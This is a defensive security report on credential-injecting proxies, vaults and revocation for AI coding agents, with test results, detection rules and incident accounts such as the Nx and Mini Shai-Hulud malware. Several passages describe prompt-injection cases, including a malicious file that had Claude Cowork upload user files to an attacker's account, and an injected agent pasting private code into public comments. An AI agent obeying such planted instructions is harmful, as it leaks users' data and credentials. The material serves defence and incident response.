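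In a Claude Code cloud session, the variables that normally hold a GitHub token contain the text `proxy-injected`, so a script that copies them gets nothing useful. If a user enters their own token in the environment's settings, Claude Code passes it into the virtual machine, where anyone who uses the environment can read it.

In July, Anthropic had no secrets store for these environments and warned users not to add API keys to them. By November, it had added "network secrets", which extend the proxy to other services. The user enters a key and the hosts it is for, and the proxy adds the key to each request after it leaves the virtual machine.

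Anthropic never adds a network secret to requests to public package registries such as npm's, so a malicious package can't use one to publish itself under the developer's name. It might be able to do so with a masked npm token in the local sandbox. But a network secret works in every session in its environment, no matter who started the session. If a company puts one in a shared environment, an attacker who hijacks any member's session can use it.

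### A test of one vault

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) tests a commercial product of this kind, Corvic Security Vault. For each outside service, the vault stores a record called a "connector" that holds the service's address and credential. The agent's code receives only the connector's name, and the vault adds the credential to requests for that address.

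Kenney and colleagues claim four properties for this design. Their results cover three:

- Code in the sandbox can't find the credential.
- The vault sends the credential only to the connector's own address.
- The sandbox has no cloud identity of its own that code could use instead.

The fourth is central management of connectors, for which they report no separate test.

They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026, the first with a connector to FRED, a source of economic data, and the second with a connector to GitHub. They decided in advance what each probe should find.

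| What they tried | Result |
|---|---|
| Searched 20 environment variables and the file that lists them | No credential |
| Looked for files in 12 common credential locations | None existed |
| Inspected a GitHub request before it left the program | No token in it |
| Called GitHub through its connector | GitHub accepted the request as signed in |
| Called three services that send back a copy of what they receive | No credential in the copies |
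| Called OpenAI's API, which had no connector | OpenAI reported that authentication was missing |
| Called the addresses where Amazon's and Google's clouds give credentials to their own servers | Both timed out after six seconds |

All 16 probes scored for security gave the expected result. The successful GitHub call matters most, because without it the other results could have come from a sandbox with no working network or credential.

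The FRED connector failed because the vault was set to put the key in a request header, while FRED requires it in the web address. FRED returned a missing-key error. Kenney and colleagues fairly describe this as a configuration mistake that leaked nothing. But because of it, only the GitHub experiment showed a working credential staying out of the agent's reach. They ran the search of the 12 file locations and the cloud address checks with the FRED connector.

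The experiments are good evidence that the design can work, but weak evidence of how well it resists attack. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, the company that makes the vault, and tested their own account. They didn't test whether a service could redirect a request and its credential to another address, or what happens if an attacker controls the approved service. Their probes were fixed checks, so they don't show what a model under prompt injection would do with a connector.

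The results also don't apply to other vendors' vaults, which may store or attach credentials differently. A company could still run similar probes on its own platform before trusting it, because they need no special access.

### Aegis OS: rules for each secret

*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that runs agents on the developer's own machine. Each agent works on a copy of the project inside a sandbox, and the developer approves its changes before they are merged. The agent gets placeholders in place of its secrets and can reach the network only through a proxy.

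Each secret has rules for which hosts, methods and paths it can be used with. For example, a rule might allow a GitHub token only to read and post within one company's repositories and to look up the signed-in user. If the agent tries to use that token to create a public snippet on GitHub, the proxy blocks the request, even though the host is correct. The proxy also simplifies each path before checking it, so an agent can't disguise a forbidden path as a permitted one.

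The proxy then scans the request's address and up to 64 KB of its body for private keys, stored secrets and text that looks like a common type of token. If it finds any, it refuses the request.

Zhao ran 80 attacks in eight groups of ten, on both macOS and Linux. Three groups concern credentials. The two middle columns show results for a sandbox that Zhao built to imitate the sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex, so they aren't measurements of either product.

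| Attacks that succeeded | No limits | Ordinary sandbox, network on | Ordinary sandbox, network off | Aegis OS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading credential files | 10 of 10 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Sending a token to an unapproved host | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Misusing an approved host or sending a token to the wrong one | 10 of 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| All 80 attacks | 80 | 68 | 48 | 0 |

The first column is 100% because Zhao wrote every attack to succeed against an unprotected agent. The comparison with the network on is fairer to the proxy, since agents need the network for much of their work. The imitation sandbox passed a real GitHub token to the agent in an environment variable, and all 20 network attacks succeeded.

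Zhao also switched off one component at a time. Without the rules for each secret, all ten attacks in the third group succeeded again, even though the sandbox and the proxy were still running. Without the rule that forces traffic through the proxy, all ten attacks in the second group succeeded again. Zhao acknowledges that this pattern is partly built in, because each group of attacks targets one component. The test shows that the components block the attacks aimed at them, but a determined attacker might still find another way out.

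The measured delays are small compared with the half second or more that a model typically needs for a turn. A policy check took 0.31 microseconds on average, and starting a sandboxed command on macOS took about 6.7 milliseconds. Zhao gives no separate time for the proxy, so the delay from scanning and forwarding requests is unknown.

Aegis OS may also reduce approval prompts. Zhao analysed 52 real agent sessions containing 28,087 tool calls and estimated that asking before every change would interrupt 53% of the calls. Under Aegis OS, with the developer approving merges for a limited time, the estimate was about 1%. All the sessions came from one organization.

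The protection works only if the developer makes the agent use Aegis OS for its commands and file changes, because any built-in tools left on would bypass it. Ordinary command-line programs encrypt their own requests, so the proxy can't scan those requests or add secrets to them unless the developer installs a certificate.

### What a hijacked agent can still do

If a proxy adds the credential to the agent's requests, an attacker who controls the agent can't copy the credential. But the attacker can still use it in place by having the agent send any request the proxy allows, so the harm depends on the proxy's rules.

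Suppose the rules let an agent post comments on issues in a company's repositories. If one of the repositories is public, a prompt injection could cause the agent to paste private source code into a comment there. The request's destination, method and path would all be permitted, and a scan for tokens wouldn't catch the code because it doesn't look like a token. Zhao acknowledges this weakness and adds that an agent could also disguise a secret by encoding it.

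Kenney and colleagues reach a similar view. They scored eight threats by multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. In their judgement, the vault cuts the risk from a key pasted into a prompt from 25 to 4. It cuts the risk from a connector with too much access only from 20 to 15, because a token that can delete data can still do so when the vault holds it. The scores are opinions from the vault's makers, but the reasoning is sound and their employer had no interest in stressing the vault's limits.

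An attacker can also supply their own credential. Anthropic describes a flaw, reported by outside researchers, in its desktop agent Claude Cowork. The sandbox had to allow connections to Anthropic's API. A malicious file gave the agent an attacker's API key and instructions to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy checked only the destination, so it let the upload through. Anthropic fixed this by rejecting any request to its API that doesn't carry the session's own token. Proxies that overwrite the credential in each request should also prevent this attack, as long as they do so for every approved host.

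An attacker can still do less through a proxy than with a stolen credential. The attacker's requests have to pass the rules, appear in the log and stop when the session ends. If the Nx malware had run behind a proxy, it would have got only a placeholder from the GitHub CLI, so nobody could have used stolen tokens two days later to expose private repositories. The malware's first upload would still have gone through if the rules let the agent create public repositories, because the proxy would have added the token to the request.

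A proxy works best with a narrow token. The service enforces the token's scope even if the proxy has a bug, and the proxy can add limits that the service doesn't offer.

### What it costs a developer and an organization

A single developer is better off using a ready-made proxy than building one. For sandboxes on the developer's own machine, Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and overwrites the login in each request with the real one, so the sandbox holds only a placeholder. Claude Code on the web takes even less work, but the developer's code goes to Anthropic's servers, and some GitHub features don't work.

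Building a proxy takes more effort. Formal's *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* describes running Claude Code with a fake API key and using a free decrypting proxy to swap in the real one. It worked, but Claude Code first required a normal browser login, which could put a real credential back where the agent runs. The same can happen in a ready-made product. Docker warns that an agent's own sign-in can write credentials inside its cloud sandboxes, and recommends saving credentials in Docker's secret store beforehand.

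A local proxy also leaves the real credential on the laptop, where malware outside the sandbox may be able to read it.

An organization has more to build. For cloud deployments, Anthropic suggests running agents on a private network with no direct route to the internet, behind a firewall that lets them reach only the proxy. Someone has to maintain the certificates, write rules for each service, and handle complaints when a rule blocks developers' work. But administrators can replace a key once for all the agents and see every agent's requests in one log, and the credentials are on a separate server, out of reach of malware on a laptop. These benefits grow with the number of agents, so a developer with one agent and two keys gains little from a central log.

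Keeping every key in one place also makes that place a more valuable target. The October break-in at OpenCode's Console, for example, put many users' keys at risk at once. Anthropic found that its custom proxy failed, while well-established components such as virtual machines held up. An organization that needs a proxy should therefore start with a widely used one and have someone attack the rules it adds before any agent relies on them.

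## How is misuse noticed, and how is access cut off?

A credential-injecting proxy logs every request an agent makes through it, but most developers' tools don't run behind one. Without a proxy, the signs of misuse are spread across the laptop, the code host, the model provider and the employer's systems, and few people can see all of them.

### Why misuse looks like ordinary work

When a thief uses a stolen bearer token, the service records a permitted request from the owner's account. OpenAI offers companies access tokens for scripts, and its *Access tokens* explains that anyone who has one can start Codex runs as the person who created it. If several teams share that token, the logs are even harder to interpret.

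When an attacker uses a cached credential on the machine where it is stored, the request also comes from the expected computer. In an interview with Okta, McCarty calls the Nx malware's use of AI tools a form of "living off the land", in which attackers abuse trusted programs already on the machine.

Elastic describes a Mac on which Claude Code ran with approval prompts switched off in July 2026. Shells running under the agent sent a login to a temporary public web address and fetched spending figures from an application there. They also opened a tunnel that made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, and installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running. All this could have been the work of an intruder setting up lasting access or a developer who wanted to check a home-made dashboard remotely. Elastic's analysts didn't settle on either explanation, even with detailed process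 records.

Even reading a credential can be normal. On the same Mac, Elastic's software recorded a command that printed Claude Code's login from the Keychain. Claude Code is expected to do this, but an infostealer could run the same command. Other cases are clearer, such as a Cursor session on another machine that tried to dump the decrypted Keychain and pick out tokens for MCP servers. Elastic's software blocked that attempt.

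### Signs that published reports used

Endpoint monitoring software records which programs a computer starts, and often the files they use and the connections they make. GitHub keeps an audit log of actions in each organization's account. Together, these records cover most of the signs of misuse below.

| Sign | Where the record is | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| A package installer starts an agent | Endpoint monitoring | The employer's security team, if it monitors the machine |
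| A script starts an agent with approval prompts off | Endpoint monitoring | The employer's security team, if it monitors the machine |
| An unexpected repository appears, or a private one becomes public | The GitHub account that owns it; for an organization's repository, also its audit log | The account's owner; the organization's administrators only for its own repositories |
| One account clones many repositories quickly | The organization's audit log | The organization's administrators |
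| Someone uses a token from a new place | GitHub's audit logs; an AI provider's session list or audit log | The account's owner or administrators, depending on the service and plan |

Elastic publishes rules for the first two signs. *Node.js Pre or Post-Install Script Execution* triggers when an npm-style install on macOS or Linux starts another program within ten seconds, which many harmless packages also do. The stricter *Elastic Defend Alert from Package Manager Install Ancestry*, listed on Detection.FYI, triggers on security alerts for processes started by a package installer. Elastic labels it low-noise and critical.

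Elastic's rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* checks whether Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, Copilot CLI or OpenCode was started with options that turn off permission prompts. It doesn't check Amazon Q, which the Nx malware also started. It reads only the command line, so it would probably miss an agent whose prompts are turned off in a settings file. Developers often use these options themselves, and a later copy of the rule on Detection.FYI is labeled "Noise: High".

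The two signs are more useful together, because a developer may well start an agent without prompts, but a package installer rarely has a reason to. The Nx install script did this, so a team that recorded both signs could have spotted it without knowing anything about the package.

Wiz advises companies to look for the Nx attack's first wave by searching their audit logs for new repositories with "s1ngularity" in the name. For the second wave, it advises searching for the same word in records of changed repository access, and for one user cloning many repositories in a short time. The thief connected through Tor and used a Python script, whose requests carried the name of a common Python library. These details help after a campaign becomes known, but the next attacker can use a different name and library.

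Detecting bulk cloning doesn't depend on a name, but someone has to be watching for it. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) reports that intruders began copying the company's repositories at 13:28 on 14 May. The security team learned of it about 43 hours later, after the intruders had published a ransom demand.

### Evidence the employer can't see

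The Nx malware created its repositories in each victim's own GitHub account, often a personal one. Wiz found that much of the evidence was therefore outside the logs of the companies whose secrets had leaked. The Nx team left notices in the repositories, but the news often didn't reach the right people at those companies. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known the attack affected them.

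AI accounts have a similar gap. Anthropic's *Managing your active sessions* describes a list of the devices and browsers signed in to a Claude account, with the approximate location and last activity of each. OpenAI's *Managing active sessions in ChatGPT* describes a list for ChatGPT too, but says it doesn't show Codex CLI sessions, so a developer who suspects that someone has copied a Codex login can't check there. The list is also unavailable to accounts linked to a company's single sign-on.

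Some paid plans include audit logs that can help companies notice misuse. OpenAI's *Codex manual* lists them for its Enterprise and Edu plans, and in June 2025 Anthropic offered them only to Enterprise organizations. These logs don't help if an employee signs in with a personal account.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential, or canary token, looks like a real key, but nobody needs it for legitimate work. When someone tries it, the service that issued it alerts the owner. Any use is therefore suspicious, which avoids much of the difficulty of distinguishing theft from normal work.

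Grafana Labs' *Canary tokens* (2025) describes an April 2025 attack in which someone exploited a flawed build job and stole secrets from the company's repositories, including decoy Amazon keys. The attacker ran TruffleHog, a program that checks which secrets work. When TruffleHog sent Amazon a request to identify the account behind a decoy, the security team received an alert within moments. The company had planted different decoys in different repositories, so the team could also tell from the alert where the attacker had got in. Grafana Labs reports that it contained the intrusion within minutes.

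TruffleHog recognizes some free decoys without contacting Amazon, so those would not have triggered an alert. The company had paid for decoys that TruffleHog couldn't recognize.

This is good evidence that decoys can work, but it is one company's account of one success. Grafana Labs also credits decoys in its review of the incident. It had planted tens of thousands of them by August 2025, yet in May 2026 it learned of the theft of its repositories from a ransom demand. It doesn't report whether any decoy set off an alert. A thief who wants only the code may never trigger one, because copying a repository doesn't require testing a key.

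Grafana Labs suggests putting decoy credentials on developers' machines too, for example in the file where Amazon's client keeps its keys. The Nx malware would have copied a decoy environment variable to its public repositories along with the real ones, and the first person to test it, whether a thief or a researcher, would have set off the alarm. A decoy could also reveal an agent that tries a key nobody gave it.

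Decoys do nothing against an attacker who only uses a signed-in tool in place. They also produce some false alarms. Grafana Labs' staff triggered several before the company announced the decoys. The company advises using few in public repositories because automatic scanners test whatever they find there.

### What to do first

A sensible response to a suspected theft has four steps:

1. Isolate the machine by disconnecting it from the network, without wiping it yet.
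2. List every credential that the hostile code could have reached, whether or not there is evidence that it took them.
3. From a clean device, revoke each credential at the service that issued it.
4. Sign in again, on a clean or rebuilt machine.

GitHub followed the first steps of this order in May 2026. After finding that a tampered editor extension had compromised an employee's device, it removed the extension and isolated the device, according to its *Investigation update* (2026). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) identifies the extension as Nx Console and reports that the attacker copied about 3,800 internal repositories.

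Isolating the machine comes before revoking its tokens partly because of a trap in Mini Shai-Hulud, the worm that also spread that month. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* explains that the malware leaves a program on the victim's computer that checks every minute, for 24 hours, whether the stolen GitHub token still works. If someone revokes the token in that time, the program deletes the user's home directory. The SANS Internet Storm Center describes the same trap and argues that it should change how people respond.

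Infinum, a software company, first told all its engineers not to revoke tokens or stop suspicious processes themselves. It then used its device-management software to check every machine for the malware's files. It planned to isolate any infected machine, copy its disk, and replace secrets only after confirming that the trap was inactive. It found no infected machines, so nobody has tested that part of the plan.

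The thief can use the token until someone revokes it. Elastic reports an average of eight minutes between infection and a thief's first login, which suggests that a developer shouldn't wait out the 24 hours. Disconnecting the machine takes seconds and should keep the program from detecting that the token has been revoked, though Infinum doesn't explain how the program treats a failed connection. For a developer with a recent backup, losing the home directory is probably less harmful than leaving a thief with access to a company's code.

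### One missed credential

Cutting off access requires a full list of the exposed credentials, as an incident at Grafana Labs shows. On 11 May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud malware ran on the company's build servers and leaked credentials. Grafana Labs replaced every credential it believed the malware had taken, but missed one. Three days later, an intruder used that credential to make a malicious change and copy all the company's repositories.

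After confirming the theft, Grafana Labs suspended the credentials and GitHub applications it knew about, and within another two hours it had suspended every GitHub application, including those with no sign of misuse. About 30 hours after confirming the theft, it replaced or suspended the last credential the intruder might have reached. Engineers then reviewed each repository before the company allowed changes to it again.

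A developer's list should cover all the places described earlier, including agents' logins, environment variables, MCP configuration files, SSH keys and browser sessions. It is safer to assume that anything the hostile code could read has been stolen.

Logging in again needs care, because malware still on the machine can copy the new login as easily as the old one. Elastic advises reviewing the agent's settings and MCP servers. Instruction files and Git hooks need the same check.

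### Logging out, deleting and revoking

Deleting a credential file removes only that copy, and the service that issued the credential still accepts any others, including a thief's. Revoking the credential makes the service reject every copy. Logging out may do either, and the documentation doesn't always make clear which.

| Action | What its maker documents |
|---|---|
| `gh auth logout` in the GitHub CLI | Removes the login from this machine but doesn't revoke the token |
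| Revoking "GitHub CLI" in GitHub's settings | Ends every token the GitHub CLI has created for the user, on all devices |
| `/logout` in Claude Code, after a Console sign-in without an API key | Removes and revokes the credential |
| `/logout` in Claude Code, after a subscription login | Logs out; Anthropic doesn't state whether this revokes the token |
| Deleting a token under "Claude Code" in Claude's settings | Removes the token and logs out Claude Code |
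| Logging out of all sessions in Claude's settings | Signs out browsers, phones and desktop apps |
| `codex logout` | Removes stored credentials; OpenAI doesn't state whether this revokes them |
| Logging out of all sessions in ChatGPT's settings | Ends sessions within 30 minutes; the session page doesn't manage Codex CLI logins |

The GitHub rows come from GitHub's *gh auth logout*, and the `/logout` rows come from Anthropic's November 2026 documentation. Running the GitHub CLI's logout command after a theft ends the user's own access but not the thief's.

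A user who suspects a theft needs two pages on the Claude website, one for the general logout and one that lists Claude Code tokens. Anthropic's *How do I log out of all active sessions?* describes both. It also explains that a website session lasts 28 days and renews whenever someone uses it, so a stolen session may not expire by itself.

Codex's documentation is the least clear. As of June 2026, OpenAI's *Command line options* says only that the logout command removes stored credentials. OpenAI's *How do I log out of all of my devices?* covers ChatGPT and the developer platform but leaves the CLI unclear. In *Add OAuth session management for OpenAI developer tools*, a user on OpenAI's forum complains that after one server is compromised, there is no way to see which machines still have a Codex login or to revoke just one. This is one user's account, but it fits OpenAI's own description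 of the session page. OpenAI advises people who suspect unauthorized activity to change their password, if they use one, and contact support. Codex's error message for revoked tokens shows that OpenAI can revoke them.

GitHub gives users more control over revoking credentials than it gives their employers. GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation* describes an option to revoke all of a user's credentials at once, meant for compromised accounts and stolen hardware. As of April 2026, according to GitHub, an organization's owners could block an application such as the GitHub CLI entirely, but they couldn't directly withdraw single sign-on approval from one person's token for it. Private DevOps cites an August 2026 announcement about revoking credentials by token type, so this may have changed.

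### How long the stolen Nx tokens kept working

Wiz checked the GitHub tokens that the Nx malware had published in August 2025. GitHub had removed the malware's repositories on the morning of 27 August.

| When Wiz checked | Leaked GitHub tokens still valid |
|---|---|
| Morning of 28 August, more than 24 hours after the removal | Almost 90% |
| Evening of 29 August | Almost 80% |
| After GitHub revoked tokens in bulk, by the evening of 30 August | About 5% |

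Out of every 1,000 leaked tokens, a little over 200 had stopped working by the evening of 29 August, about two and a half days after the repositories disappeared. GitHub's action disabled roughly another 750 within a day. The first figure may overstate how many tokens victims revoked, since some could already have been invalid when the malware copied them.

The delay mattered because almost nine in ten tokens still worked when the second wave began on 28 August. More than 1,700 users were affected, so the thief probably had about 1,500 working tokens. If GitHub had revoked the tokens when it removed the repositories, most of the private repositories that the thief exposed would probably have stayed private.

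Wiz's other findings suggest that many of the victims who failed to act didn't know they needed to, though Wiz didn't ask why. Some may have seen only that a strange repository had appeared and then disappeared. Others may have logged out of the GitHub CLI and assumed that this was enough.

When Wiz published its analysis, at least five days after the theft, more than 40% of the leaked npm tokens still worked, almost 100 in all. That was a larger share than for the GitHub tokens after the bulk revocation. Anyone holding an npm token that permitted publishing could have started another attack like the one on Nx.

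These figures are strong evidence against leaving revocation to the victims. The company that issued the tokens could revoke them in bulk without first contacting each user. Anyone who runs software with a revoked token has to sign in again, but that is much less harmful than having a company's code made public.

GitHub's *Credential revocation API to revoke exposed PATs is now generally available* (2025) announced a service that lets anyone who finds a personal access token have GitHub revoke it, without signing in. GitHub emails the owner and records the revocation in the owner's log. In August 2025 the service didn't accept the type of token that the GitHub CLI creates, so researchers who found those tokens in the Nx leak couldn't use it. GitHub (2026) added that type in March, and GitHub's *Revocation* describes how to submit a list of tokens.

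This service could now shorten a leak like the Nx one, but the Mini Shai-Hulud worm makes it riskier to use. For some victims, the worm publishes the stolen token with a threat to wipe the owner's computer if anyone revokes it. A researcher who reports such a token could trigger the wipe before the owner disconnects the machine.

Revoking tokens in bulk also requires knowing which ones leaked. The Nx malware published what it stole, so GitHub and Wiz could find it. The codexui-android thief kept the stolen Codex logins private, so OpenAI would have had to work out whose logins to revoke, or revoke those of everyone who might have used the package.
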